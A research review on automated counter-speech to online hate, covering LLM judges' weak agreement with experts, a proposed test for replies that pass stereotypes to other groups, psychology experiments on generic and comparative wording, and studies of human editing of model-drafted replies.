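*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models used as judges agreed less on matters of interpretation, such as safety and cultural sensitivity. It concludes that they may be better suited to assessing clear, surface-level signals than to making judgements that depend on context. Whether a reply insults a group it mentions only in passing often depends on context.

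Agreement measures that correct for chance can also mislead when nearly all scores are the same. In the study by Damo and colleagues, the English raters gave identical grammar scores 96% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, one such measure, was −0.02. It is therefore best to report both raw and corrected agreement.

### LLM judges against experts

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, had 12 language models score up to 1,400 human-written replies that experts had already scored. All 12 were open-weight models, which anyone can download. They judged four dimensions:

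- **relevance:** how well the reply addresses the hateful post
- **coherence:** whether it gives specific, coherent arguments against the post
- **aggressiveness:** how confrontational or inflammatory its language is
- **suitableness:** whether someone could use it without editing

The researchers tried three kinds of prompt for each model and dimension, which made 144 combinations. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The best result was 0.19, for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence, which is only "slight" agreement on a common scale. Of the 144 combinations, 38 did clearly better than random scoring, and none of these concerned suitableness. Four of the models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations.

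The models were somewhat better at ranking replies than at scoring them. The correlation between their rankings and the experts' reached 0.43. When the models had to choose the better of two replies to the same post, or call a tie, kappa reached 0.25. Turning Qwen's separate scores into such choices gave a higher kappa, 0.35.

Models agreed much more with each other than with the experts. When OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B compared pairs of replies for coherence, their kappa with each other was 0.76, but neither model's kappa with the experts exceeded 0.21. Damo and colleagues found a similar result for cogency. Alpha was 0.64 among the English human raters and 0.62 among the LLM judges across all three languages, but only 0.08 between human raters and LLM judges in English.

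A second model's agreement with the first is therefore weak evidence that a reply is acceptable. The models may judge replies in similar ways, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Alali and colleagues suggest a more modest use for several judges: sending the replies they disagree about to people. This could save some work, but it would miss any harmful reply that all the judges rate favorably, such as the Spanish one with the slur.

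The study left out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and most of the models it tested date from 2024. Current models may well agree better with experts, but a builder should check that before relying on them. Better agreement on these four dimensions would still not solve the problem of newly named groups. For example, "Americans can also be drunkards" is relevant and fairly mild, and an expert could consider it usable without editing, even though it applies the stereotype to another group.

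### No score for the newly named group

None of these studies scores harm to a group first mentioned in the reply, though such a measure may exist elsewhere. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) comes close because it has a category for replies that address the hateful speaker, including those that refer to the speaker's own social group. A reply like "You Americans drink just as much" would fit, but the category records only the reference to Americans, not whether the reply insults them.

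Mun and colleagues' label "alternate groups" is closer to what a builder needs. They asked GPT-4 whether a reply countered a stereotype by pointing to other groups with similar characteristics, and gave "men can also be emotional" as an example.

GPT-4's F1 score of 0.60 for this label is weak. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that belong to the category with the share of replies in the category that the program flags. The score here is an average for replies with and without another group. Because most replies had none, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 0.45.

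One comment compared transgender people's sense of their bodies with an amputee's phantom limbs. The experts counted amputees as another group, but GPT-4 missed them, perhaps because the comparison is a brief aside. The comparison is also not an insult, so even if a model detected every mention of another group, someone would still have to decide whether what the reply says about that group is harmful.

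These figures are from 2023, and newer models are probably better at this. But a builder who wants to rely on one would need a new set of replies labelled by people, preferably with separate labels for mentioning a group and for attributing a bad trait to it.

### A test built from published parts

Existing studies supply most of what is needed to test replies for harm to other groups. The test below is an illustration, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

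1. **Extract every pair of a group and a trait from the reply.** Allaway and colleagues split stereotypes into a group, a relation and a quality, and a language model can do the same with replies. It should also note whether the reply asserts the trait, softens it or denies it.
2. **Drop the pairs about the target group.** These need a check of their own, because a reply can also give the target group a new bad trait.
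3. **Compare the remaining pairs with collections of known stereotypes.** One is the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which records the groups that social media posts target and the stereotypes they imply. Another is BiasShades, the set of 304 stereotypes in 16 languages that Stepanova and colleagues drew on.
4. **Send every match to raters from the group named.** They can say whether the reply suggests that their group has the trait, and whether they would object to seeing it.

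The table applies the first three steps to some replies. The replies about the Irish and about people in general are invented, and the others are shortened versions of replies that language models wrote or researchers used.

| Reply | Target group | Pair left after step 2 | Likely result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lots of people can be drunkards | Scots | None, since it names no group | No match |
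| The Irish can also be drunkards | Scots | Irish people, drunkards | Match |
| Many other ethnic and cultural groups also struggle with alcoholism | Native Americans | Unnamed ethnic groups, alcoholism | No match, although the reply can do harm |
| Women have fewer accidents than men | Women | Men, more accidents | Match only if the collection covers men as drivers |
| Are men who decide not to have children also "faggots"? | Women | Men and gay men, a slur | Match if the program treats the slur as naming gay men |

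The reply about Native Americans names no other group in particular, so an extra rule is needed. A program could send every reply that contains a phrase such as "other groups" or "other cultures" to raters from several minorities.

Comparisons are also difficult because the stereotype may only be implied. The reply about accidents is favorable to women, so the program has to infer the negative claim about men. Extracting stereotypes from replies may therefore be harder than extracting them from hateful posts. GPT-4 did very well on posts in the study by Mun and colleagues, but they did not test it on replies.

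The matching also has to recognise different wordings, since "The Irish can't stay off the bottle" doesn't contain the word "drunkards". Stepanova and colleagues partly address this by having two language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype, such as "Women chatter constantly" for "Women talk a lot". Automatic filters then removed paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning or contradicted it. Native speakers of four languages accepted at least 91% of the samples they checked. A program could compare each pair with these paraphrases as well as with the original stereotypes.

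But a collection contains only stereotypes already recorded, so this test would miss the new ones that Fraser and colleagues feared replies would spread. Stereotypes also differ between countries, so a remark that is harmless in one place may be an old insult in another. BiasShades helps a little because it records whether people recognise each stereotype in different languages and regions. Raters should also see a random sample of the replies that had no match, to find out what the collections leave out.

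### Why a random panel is not enough

The last step calls for raters from the group named because a random panel will usually contain none. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of the population. Each randomly chosen rater then has a 98% chance of not belonging to it. For a panel of 12, about the number who rated each reply in the gender study, the chance that nobody belongs to it is 78%:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

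If a group makes up 2% of the rater pool, a panel of three randomly chosen raters has a 94% chance of including no one from that group. A builder would need 149 random raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member.

One member would not make much difference in any case. If that person objects to the reply and the other 11 do not, only 8% of the panel sees a problem. That is well below the 35.8% average in the study by Nejadgholi and colleagues, so the reply would look unusually harmless.

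People outside the group can sometimes recognise an insult to it, especially a well-known one. But they may not know the less familiar stereotypes, or how tired members of the group are of hearing them.

Nor can one member speak for the whole group. Suppose that 30% of its members would object to a reply. A panel of three members has a 34% chance of including none of them:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

With 12 members, the chance falls to about 1%. Recruiting 12 people from a small group takes longer and costs more than recruiting 12 people at random, so it makes sense to narrow down the replies first.

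### What a clean result allows

Suppose that a builder tests 300 randomly chosen replies in this way and the raters find none of them harmful. The true rate could still be about 1%. If one reply in 100 were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones in a row would be about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the 5% cut-off that statisticians commonly use, the test rules out rates of harmful replies above about 1%, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a program that posts a million replies would post 10,000 harmful ones. The real number may be much lower, but this test can't show that.

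If none of the tested replies is harmful, dividing 3 by the number tested gives roughly the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies. The limit is about 1% for 300 replies and about 0.1% for 3,000, which still allows 1,000 harmful replies in a million.

The calculation assumes the raters recognise every harmful reply. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 20,000 replies in a million. The calculation also assumes the 300 replies resemble those the program will post. A test on stereotypes about women is weak evidence of how the program will reply to stereotypes about Ethiopians, which it could pass on to many more groups.

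An overall rate can also hide a problem with one group. If the 300 replies are spread evenly over 25 target groups, each group has only 12. Twelve clean replies about Ethiopians are compatible with a harmful rate of up to 22% for that group:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

A builder with limited money could test more replies of the riskiest types, such as broadening exceptions and statistical comparisons. The share of harmful replies in that sample would be higher than the program's overall rate, so the builder would have to weight each type of reply by how often the program uses it.

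## Measuring what readers believe afterwards

A reply that offends nobody can still change what readers believe about a group. For example, a reader who sees "Men can also be vain" in answer to "Women are vain" may like the reply, may come to think women are less vain, and may come to think men are vainer. These effects have to be measured separately, since a reply can have any one of them without the others. Researchers studying counter-speech have mostly measured whether people like a reply. The best evidence on what readers come to believe about the newly named group comes from psychologists who study how people understand generics.

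### What a claim suggests about groups it leaves out

Moty and Rhodes (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Things We Say*, studied what people infer about a group that a speaker doesn't mention. In their first study, 287 children aged four to six and 56 adults learned about two invented groups, Zarpies and Gorps, and heard a generic statement about one of them, such as "Zarpies are good at baking pizza". According to the magazine The Psychologist, nearly all the adults and the oldest children then said that a new Gorp would be bad at baking pizza. Children began to draw this conclusion at about four and a half. They did not draw it when the statement was about one particular Zarpie.

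In a later experiment, children drew conclusions about the unmentioned group only when the narrator lived in the neighbourhood, not when the narrator was visiting for the first time. They seem to have reasoned that someone who knew both groups would have mentioned both if both could bake.

The post "Women are vain" probably makes readers think men are less vain than they thought before. If the reply "Men can also be vain" then raises readers' estimate of men's vanity, part of that rise may only undo the effect of the original post. A fair test has to separate this correction from new harm to men.

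The same reasoning suggests two other effects that these experiments did not test. The reply "Americans can also be drunkards" might make Canadians look sober, since the writer could have mentioned Canadians and didn't. Readers may also infer less from a reply if they know that a program wrote it and doubt that the program has any information about Americans.

### What "can" does to the newly named group

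In *Not all generics are created equal*, Arnold, Mukherji and Rhodes (2024) tested a sentence with almost the same form as a broadening exception. Adults read "Zarpies make pizzas", followed by "Gorps can make pizzas too". They then estimated how many members of each group make pizzas, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). They did the same for 11 other activities, looks and traits, such as playing basketball, having long hair and being funny. The table compares the average estimates for the two groups.

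| Experiment | Participants | Sentence about Gorps | Estimate for Gorps compared with Zarpies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 students | "Gorps can make pizzas too" | 30 points lower |
| 1 | (same experiment) | "Gorps make pizzas" | No clear difference |
| 2 | 157 students | "Gorps can make pizzas" | 33 points lower |
| 3 | 167 adults, about half of them students | "Gorps can make pizzas too" | 21 points lower |
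| 3 | (same experiment) | "Gorps make pizzas too" | 2 points lower |
| 4 | 188 adults, who read a conversation | "Gorps can make pizzas too" | 18 points lower |
| 4 | (same experiment) | "Gorps make pizzas too" | 2 points lower |

The word "can" causes nearly all of the difference, and "too" causes very little. Participants also thought that the Gorps were less interested in making pizzas and worse at it. When people in the second experiment read about only one group, "can" lowered the estimate by 15 points, about half as much as when they read about both. Readers seem to notice that the writer could have used the same words for both groups but chose weaker ones for one of them.

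The researchers excluded a quarter of the participants in experiment 1 and a third in experiment 3, mostly for admitting they hadn't paid attention or for misremembering the study's purpose. In experiment 4 they excluded only 12 of 200 people and the result was much the same, so careless participants are unlikely to explain the result.

Arnold and colleagues see the result as a problem for replies such as "Boys can wear makeup too", which leave makeup looking like something for girls. When the stereotype is an insult, the same result limits the harm to the other group, because readers of "Men can also be vain" will probably not conclude that men are as vain as women. But women still look like the vainer sex, and a broadening exception is meant to challenge that comparison.

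These experiments did not test participants who heard only about Zarpies and then judged Gorps. The preprint *Examining the efficacy of a common response to stereotypical generics* includes that comparison, with 405 adults and 365 children aged four to seven. Replies with "can" did not make participants see the two groups as equal, but they appeared to help compared with not mentioning the other group. "Helping" presumably means that people linked the trait more strongly to the newly named group, which is the purpose of the reply when the trait is makeup but would be the harm that Allaway and colleagues warned about when it is drunkenness.

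This is the closest evidence so far that a broadening exception passes a trait on, but it is indirect. Readers have no existing opinions about Gorps, as they do about men, Americans and the Irish. Arnold and colleagues point out that an existing stereotype could act like the first sentence in their experiments, or be too firm for one reply to change.

### Contradicting, narrowing and broadening

A reply can also correct the generic claim itself. Foster-Hanson, Leslie and Rhodes (2022), in *Speaking of Kinds*, tested such corrections on 497 children aged four to seven, using invented kinds of people and animals in one study and gender in another. In an example from Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, one speaker says "Zarpies have striped hair", and another either contradicts the claim ("No they don't!") or narrows it to one individual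 ("No, this Zarpie has striped hair"). Children formed more essentialist beliefs after the contradiction, where both speakers had talked about Zarpies as a kind even though they disagreed about the hair.

Narrowing a claim to one individual made children less likely to think that a category explains what its members are like. In the study of gender, broadening a claim to a larger category was the only correction that reduced support for norms about how boys and girls should behave. No correction changed the children's beliefs about whether traits are inherited.

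"Broadening" here means replacing the original group with a larger category that contains it, for example replacing girls with children. The universal statement "Lots of people can be vain" is similar. "Men can also be vain" names a different group and still sorts people by gender, so this study doesn't support it.

The ten ways of answering in the earlier table don't include narrowing, though it would suit some posts well. If someone tells a story about a drunken Scottish neighbour and concludes that Scots are drunkards, a program could reply that the story is about one man. The reply names no other group and needs no facts beyond those in the post. It wouldn't work against a post that states the stereotype without a story.

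Research on parents also suggests that generalizing about a group can undermine a well-meant message. Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their children, aged three to five. Children whose parents used more generics (general statements about a group) about gender held more essentialist and stereotyped beliefs, even when the generics contradicted stereotypes. The researchers suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!" But the study is correlational. Parents who see boys and girls as fundamentally different tend to use more generics, and they may pass on that belief in other ways.

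Researchers disagree about whether generics lead children to essentialism. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) taught 240 American children about an invented group, using generics about either biological or cultural traits. Children aged four and five thought that members of the group had learned the traits from others. Older children thought so for cultural traits, but saw the group in essentialist terms when the traits were biological. Rhodes and colleagues objected to an earlier study by Noyes and Keil, arguing that essentialism has several parts and that a study of one part cannot rule out effects on the rest. The objection is reasonable, but Rhodes co-wrote most of the research finding that generics do lead to essentialism, so independent replications would be valuable.

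### From children to adults on social media

Several of these findings may not apply to adults who read replies online. Rhodes and colleagues report that adults pay more attention than children to what a generic says about a group. For example, adults can understand "Black people face discrimination" as a statement about society, though they often don't interpret it that way at first. Adults also have decades of experience with real groups. A child in an experiment usually hears a calm speaker with no reason to mislead, whereas a reply on social media comes from a stranger in the middle of an argument. In addition, most of the children studied were American, from the racial majority and fairly well-off families.

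People often misremember a quantified statement as a generic. Young children do this with many different quantifiers, while adults do it with "all", "most" and "many" but not with "some". A reader may therefore remember "Many men can also be shallow", the wording Mun and colleagues used, as "Men are shallow". "Some men are shallow" should be safer, though nobody seems to have tested it in a reply to a stereotype.

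### "Girls are as good as boys at math"

Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, showed that a sentence saying two groups are equal can still favour one of them. They divided 640 American adults into five groups of 128. Four groups each read a differently worded short summary of a real analysis that had found no difference between girls' and boys' results in mathematics. The fifth read nothing. Participants then said either which gender is naturally better at mathematics or which has to work harder to be good at it. The table combines the answers to both questions.

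| Wording in the summary | Participants who credited boys with more natural ability or less need for effort |
|---|---|
| No summary | 67% |
| "Girls do as well as boys" | 71% |
| "Boys do as well as girls" | 32% |
| "Girls and boys do equally well" | 52% |
| "Boys and girls do equally well" | 53% |

People treat the group at the end of the comparison as the standard and assume it has more natural talent. "Girls do as well as boys" therefore left the stereotype in place. "Boys do as well as girls" replaced it with the opposite belief, and 68% of participants now favoured girls. Only the sentences that named boys and girls together brought the answers close to the even split expected from people who see no difference.

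The reversed sentence passed a disadvantage from girls to boys without a false statement or an insult. A rater would probably have missed this. People said such sentences were not biased when the researchers asked them directly.

These sentences can also create a stereotype where none existed. In *Just as good*, Chestnut, Zhang and Markman (2021) found that children learned new stereotypes this way, even about invented skills such as "yuzzing".

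The result suggests that "Men are as vain as women" would keep women as the standard of vanity, while "Women are as vain as men" could make men the standard. The "also" in "Men can also be vain" refers back to women and may similarly keep them as the standard. "Men and women are equally vain" would avoid setting a standard, but it would accuse everyone of vanity and make a claim that needs evidence.

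The effect is weaker in people who notice and distrust such wording. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, ran two experiments with 1,593 adults in all. In the first, they asked which part of the summary had influenced people's answers. Among the 29% who did not mention the sentences about equality, 77% favoured boys after reading "girls do just as well as boys", compared with 35% after "boys do just as well as girls". Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. Holmes and colleagues think many of these readers understood the hidden suggestion and rejected it because they recognised a stereotype.

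This defence seems to disappear when there is no stereotype to recognise. In part of the second experiment, the summary compared children from Montana and Wyoming, and readers who mentioned the sentences were affected about as much as those who didn't. Overall, 65% favoured Montana when it was the standard and 43% when it was not. Readers may therefore be less wary when a program's reply names an unexpected group, because they have never learned to distrust that claim.

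Holmes and colleagues also mention a comparison from earlier research, "Christians are just as likely as Muslims to commit terrorist acts", which is close to a real broadening exception. Readers seem to resist it more than the sentences about mathematics, perhaps because the stereotype is stronger or morally more serious. Such a reply could still do harm by accusing Christians and by treating Muslims as the standard for terrorism.

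### What the Implicit Association Test measures

People asked about their prejudices may give the answer they think is respectable. The Implicit Association Test is meant to avoid this by measuring how quickly people sort words. Kiritchenko and colleagues used a version about gender, careers and family.

Participants see one word at a time and press one of two keys. The words are women's names such as Emily, men's names such as Daniel, career words such as "salary" and family words such as "wedding". In one part of the test, women's names share a key with family words, and men's names share the other with career words. In another part, women's names share a key with career words, and men's names with family words. Someone who associates women with family should find the second arrangement harder and respond more slowly.

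The result is a D-score, the difference between the average times divided by their standard deviation, which measures how much the times vary. Suppose that someone takes 750 milliseconds per word with the stereotypical arrangement and 870 with the reversed one, and that the standard deviation is 240:

(870 − 750) ÷ 240 = 0.5

A score of 0 means no difference, and a higher score means a stronger association of women with family and men with careers. The real calculation averages two such scores and adds a time penalty for mistakes.

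A D-score is relative, like the gap between two groups discussed earlier, so it can fall because readers associate men less with careers. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe an older experiment by Dasgupta and Greenwald that has the same problem. After participants saw pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people, their implicit racial bias fell, but they may only have come to think worse of white people.

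### The experiment with 1,247 readers

Kiritchenko and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, they had 1,247 participants: 621 women, 606 men and 20 others. Everyone read ten short exchanges in the style of social media, each consisting of a post and a reply. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four conditions:

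- **Control:** ten exchanges on neutral subjects such as hiking and pets.
- **Stereotype:** five neutral exchanges, and five in which a stereotype about women received a noncommittal reply.
- **Broadening universals:** the same stereotypes, with replies from ChatGPT about people in general.
- **Counter-facts:** the same stereotypes, with replies from ChatGPT that offered statistics or research findings.

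The study used the five pairs of stereotypes and universals described earlier. One universal was the reply that gender does not determine driving ability. Participants took the Implicit Association Test straight after reading.

Average D-scores were the same or slightly lower in the two conditions with counter-statements, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A pilot study with 184 people showed a similar pattern. The researchers then broke the results down by gender and by age (up to 35 and over 35). The table shows the results they singled out, all comparing counter-facts with the control condition. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

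| Participants | Bias after counter-facts, compared with control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All men | Lower | 0.08 |
| Everyone over 35 | Lower | 0.01 |
| Women over 35 | Lower | 0.03 |
| Men over 35 | Lower | 0.08 |
| Women up to 35 | Higher | 0.09 |

The researchers call all five results significant, but three of them, including the increase among younger women, miss the usual cut-off of 0.05. The number of comparisons is also a problem. There are nine sets of participants (everyone together, the two genders, the two age groups and the four combinations of gender and age), and comparing three conditions with the control in each set gives 27 comparisons. Even if no condition had any effect, about three of the 27 would have a p-value below 0.1. The sets also overlap, so the five results are not independent evidence. The fall among older participants is the most credible result, but it still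 needs to be replicated.

To measure the effect of a reply, a builder needs to compare the counter-fact condition with the stereotype condition, in which the reply was noncommittal. A program replies to a post that readers have already seen, whereas people in the control condition saw no stereotypes. Among younger participants, bias was higher than in the control condition whenever stereotypes were present, whether or not counter-facts followed. The stereotypes themselves may have caused much of the increase, although the bias score was highest after counter-facts.

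Two features of the study could have hidden a real benefit. The test measured associations with careers and family, but the replies discussed matters such as driving and emotional stability. Two of the five counter-facts also used wording that makes men the standard, which Chestnut and Markman had found ineffective. One called women "just as assertive as men" and the other called them "just as safe and competent drivers as men".

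The researchers did not check whether the counter-facts were true, so a false statistic may have contributed to any fall in older readers' bias. The experiment cannot show whether accurate facts work better than invented ones.

### Direct questions, hidden questions and liking

Participants also rated their agreement with five statements, such as that women are generally not as smart as men. The average bias score was 17 out of 100 and hardly differed between conditions. Men scored higher than women on these questions, but women had higher D-scores. The two measures were unrelated within either gender, so a reply that improves one won't necessarily improve the other.

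To get more honest answers, the researchers also showed participants a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half saw four harmless statements, such as "Beer is better than wine", and the other half saw the same four plus "Men are better leaders than women". If the average is 2.00 for the short list and 2.11 for the long one, about 11% agree with the extra statement. The study found that about 11% agreed with the leadership statement and about 42% agreed that women are better caretakers than men.

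Men showed substantially more of this hidden bias after broadening universals than in the other conditions. That would be worrying if it were reliable, but the method is imprecise. Each condition had about 310 people, so about 156 saw each version of a list. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for one list is about 22 percentage points either way:

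1.96 × √(1/156 + 1/156) ≈ 0.22

Averaging the two lists narrows this margin, but looking at men alone widens it again.

Liking a reply was a poor guide to its effect. Participants rated both types of counter-statement about 65 out of 100 for enjoyment and 64 for effectiveness. Women gave higher ratings than men, yet the replies appeared to change women's bias less. People who openly agreed with more stereotypes liked the replies less, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Ratings did not correlate with D-scores. A builder who keeps the replies that people enjoy may therefore be choosing ones that appeal to readers who already agree with them.

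The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading ten more exchanges like the ones they had seen. In the main study, people asked for more if they had read counter-statements, but the pilot result for universals was in the opposite direction. The researchers suspect the question confused people and treat the result as inconclusive.

### Replies to real posts on X

Experiments with paid readers leave out much of what happens on a real platform, where people can ignore a reply, mock it or answer back. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention a study by Bär and others that tested automatic replies on people who had written hateful posts on X. Language-model replies that encouraged empathy or warned of consequences did little to change those people's attitudes.

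This result matters for two approaches that Fraser and colleagues had rated among the best. But it concerns people who write hateful posts, who are probably the hardest to persuade. Bystanders may react differently, and they are harder to study on a real site because most of them read without leaving a public trace. The replies appealed to empathy or warned the poster, so the result provides little evidence about broadening exceptions.

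### The missing experiment on newly named groups

None of these studies measured whether readers think worse of a real group after a reply attaches an insult to it. Arnold and colleagues come closest, but they used invented groups and neutral or flattering traits. Kiritchenko and colleagues used real stereotypes, but their broadening replies named no other group, and their main test could not distinguish views of women from views of men.

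An experiment could settle the question by measuring beliefs about each group separately. Participants would read a few ordinary exchanges and then estimate how many out of 100 Scots, Irish people and Canadians drink too much. The groups would appear in random order, mixed in with questions on other subjects. No reply mentions Canadians, so the estimates for them would show whether readers had come to think that everyone drinks more. The table shows four conditions with invented results.

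| Condition | Estimate for Scots | Estimate for the Irish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral exchanges only | 15 | 15 |
| "Scots are drunkards", with a noncommittal reply | 20 | 13 |
| The same post, with "The Irish can also be drunkards" | 19 | 18 |
| The same post, with "Lots of people can be drunkards" | 18 | 14 |

In this example, the broadening exception raises the estimate for the Irish by 5 points compared with a noncommittal reply. Two of those points only undo the effect of the post, which made the Irish look more sober by leaving them out. The other 3 points are new harm, because readers now think worse of the Irish than people who saw neither the post nor the reply. The universal helps Scots slightly more and does no such harm. Real results could look quite different.

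The experiment would have to be fairly large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points:

16 × (20 ÷ 3)² ≈ 711

A study with four conditions would need about 2,850 people, more than twice as many as Kiritchenko and colleagues had. With about 310 people per condition, as they had, researchers could expect to detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more.

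The choice of groups matters as much as the number of people, so the experiment should include a dominant group such as men, a group that already suffers from the same stereotype, and a group with no known connection to the trait. The findings of Holmes and colleagues suggest that readers may be least on their guard when the group has no known connection. Ideally, the same people would be asked again a week later, because a lasting shift matters more than a brief one. The experiment should also include enough members of the newly named group to measure how the reply affects their view of themselves. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a study in which women who read about people in untraditional jobs, such as a female surgeon, came to see themselves less as leaders. If a reply meant to help can have that effect, one that adds an insult should be tested at least as carefully.

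## Deciding whether a reply may be posted

The measured effects of automatic replies on readers are small or uncertain, so no large proven benefit offsets the harm of a bad reply. A builder can let the program post everything it writes, let it post only low-risk kinds of reply, have a person edit each draft, or not reply at all.

### Posting without review

Full automation is easiest to justify when many accounts attack one person, which is known as dogpiling. A charity can't write hundreds of answers by hand in an afternoon. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, suggest that replies to dogpiling may have to put quantity before quality.

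Allaway and colleagues warned that someone could use mass-produced counter-statements to overwhelm a site, and they called for regulation to develop alongside the technology. Mass production also multiplies unintentional mistakes. A program can post a false claim, such as that Michael Jackson was Ethiopian, under every post about Ethiopians on the same day, whereas a volunteer who believed it would probably post it once.

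Researchers who build these systems mostly advise against letting them run alone. Damo and colleagues write that language models should not do this task autonomously, because their replies may be biased, harmful or inaccurate. Fraser and colleagues want the technology to assist users who "remain in control", though they add "wherever possible", which leaves some room for automation.

### Posting only low-risk replies

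A builder could let the program post only broadening universals and denunciations. But asking for a low-risk reply doesn't guarantee getting one. When researchers wanted broadening exceptions, ChatGPT often wrote broadening universals instead. That mistake did little harm, but the opposite one would insult another group. A second model could check the type of reply, although GPT-4 was poor at spotting mentions of other groups in 2023.

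Fixed templates are more predictable, but they can produce absurd replies. The template for universals turns "Muslims are terrorists" into "Lots of people can be terrorists", which a charity would not want to post.

A safer version would have people write and check a few dozen replies in advance, and the program would only choose among them. One careful review would then cover thousands of posts. The program could still choose a reply that doesn't fit the post, and regular readers would notice the repetition.

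Low-risk replies also tend to contain no facts, which can mislead readers. When Martone and colleagues tried out a survey on five volunteers, some replies challenged a stereotype but ignored a false claim in the same post, and the volunteers concluded that the claim must be true. Five people is a very small sample, but the inference is natural. If a post gives a false crime figure, replying with only a general remark about tolerance may make the figure seem accurate.

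### How experts edited a model's drafts

In 2026, Martone and colleagues studied human editing using 108 invented hateful messages about Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, migrants, women, people with disabilities and Jews, each containing a stereotype and misinformation. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drafted three two-sentence replies to each message, one based on a fact-checking article, one on material that charities had published against stereotypes, and one on both.

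The editors were 11 professional fact-checkers and 12 charity workers from seven organisations in four countries. Each saw the message, the draft reply, the documents it was based on and a set of writing guidelines. They had to make the reply sound natural, make it follow the guidelines and check its information against the documents. They also marked the passages that supported the reply, which makes it harder to approve a figure without finding it in the documents.

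The table shows how much they changed. The edit rate is the number of words an editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the reply. Editing a reply at a rate above 0.4 takes about as much work as writing it from scratch.

| Source of the draft | Editors | Drafts | Share changed | Average edit rate of changed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking article | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
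| Charity material | Charity workers | 108 | 73.1% | 0.36 |
| Both | Fact-checkers | 32 | 43.8% | 0.29 |
| Both | Charity workers | 76 | 68.4% | 0.35 |

The editors left 40% of the drafts unchanged, and Martone and colleagues count these as adequate. This may overcount adequate drafts, because only one expert saw each one. Among drafts based on both kinds of document, charity workers changed far more than fact-checkers did. The charity workers may have been fussier about style, or the fact-checkers may have missed things. Fact-checkers did more often leave in the stock phrase "it's important to recognize", which charity workers tended to cut.

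Six volunteers then compared the model's original replies with the experts' edited versions, using only replies that the experts had changed heavily. Across 99 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for precise and complete information, and 63 times for sounding natural. They preferred the model's original in about a third of the comparisons. Volunteers agreed with each other on naturalness no more than would be expected by chance.

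Nobody counted the factual errors before and after editing, so we don't know how many remained. One published example suggests that even careful editing leaves small faults. The draft answered a message that quoted Barack Obama against immigration. It stated that Obama had expressed concerns but also thought that securing the borders was not enough. The fact-checker added that this was in 2005, "When Senator of Illinois". This wording is ambiguous, because the source gives his title as United States senator from Illinois, and he had earlier sat in the state's own senate. The fact-checker also deleted a sentence about what immigrants contribute, because it didn't suit fact-checkers' impartial style. The edited reply is more precise, but it no longer defends immigrants.

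Drafts based on both kinds of document avoid some of this narrowness. When 37 people rated the edited replies, those based on both kinds corrected false claims about as well as the fact-checkers' replies and challenged stereotypes at least as well as the charities' replies. A builder who provides drafts for editing should therefore supply both kinds of document.

Editing took 44 hours, or about eight minutes a reply. At that rate, a million replies would take about 133,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 80 people. A large platform could afford that, but a charity would have to choose which posts to answer.

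### What a reviewer can miss

The experts in this study had the right document in front of them. A reviewer who has only the draft will find it much harder to catch a plausible false statistic. Fraser and colleagues accepted many false or untraceable facts when they judged replies only by whether they sounded believable, but that doesn't show how often a reviewer who checks sources would make the same mistake.

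Reviewers can also miss a slight to a group they don't belong to. Staff at a charity for Muslim women may be excellent at reviewing replies about Muslims, but if a draft defends Muslims by mentioning Hindus, they may all miss something a Hindu reader would notice. The reviewer therefore needs to answer a separate question about each group the draft names, as in the test for newly named groups described earlier.

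Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose 100 drafts contain a false figure and one reviewer catches 70. A second reviewer who independently catches 70% of the remaining 30 would leave 9. But if both reviewers judge figures by whether they sound right, the second may miss the same 30.

A builder can measure this by planting drafts with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer stops. The test needs a fairly large number of planted drafts, because a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20, or 70%, could have a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors should include slights to other groups as well as false figures, and someone has to make sure that none of these drafts is posted.

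### What charities ask before they reply

Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of counter-speech and held focus groups with five British charities working against gender-based violence. One group was made up of young activists who had survived such violence. The charities discussed real hateful posts, mostly from X, and how they would respond.

They first considered whether to reply at all, asking when the post had appeared, how many people had seen and shared it, how many followers its writer had, and whether the writer often posted such things. Answering an old post can bring it new attention. Some charities have strict policies against engaging with perpetrators, and people who reply have to consider their own safety. It also matters whether the writer knows the victim, because someone spreading lies within a small community poses a different problem from a stranger.

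Most research systems can't take any of this into account because existing collections of hateful posts lack these details. About 43% of the resources that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed don't even mention the target group. A program that doesn't know the target group also can't tell which groups in its reply are new.

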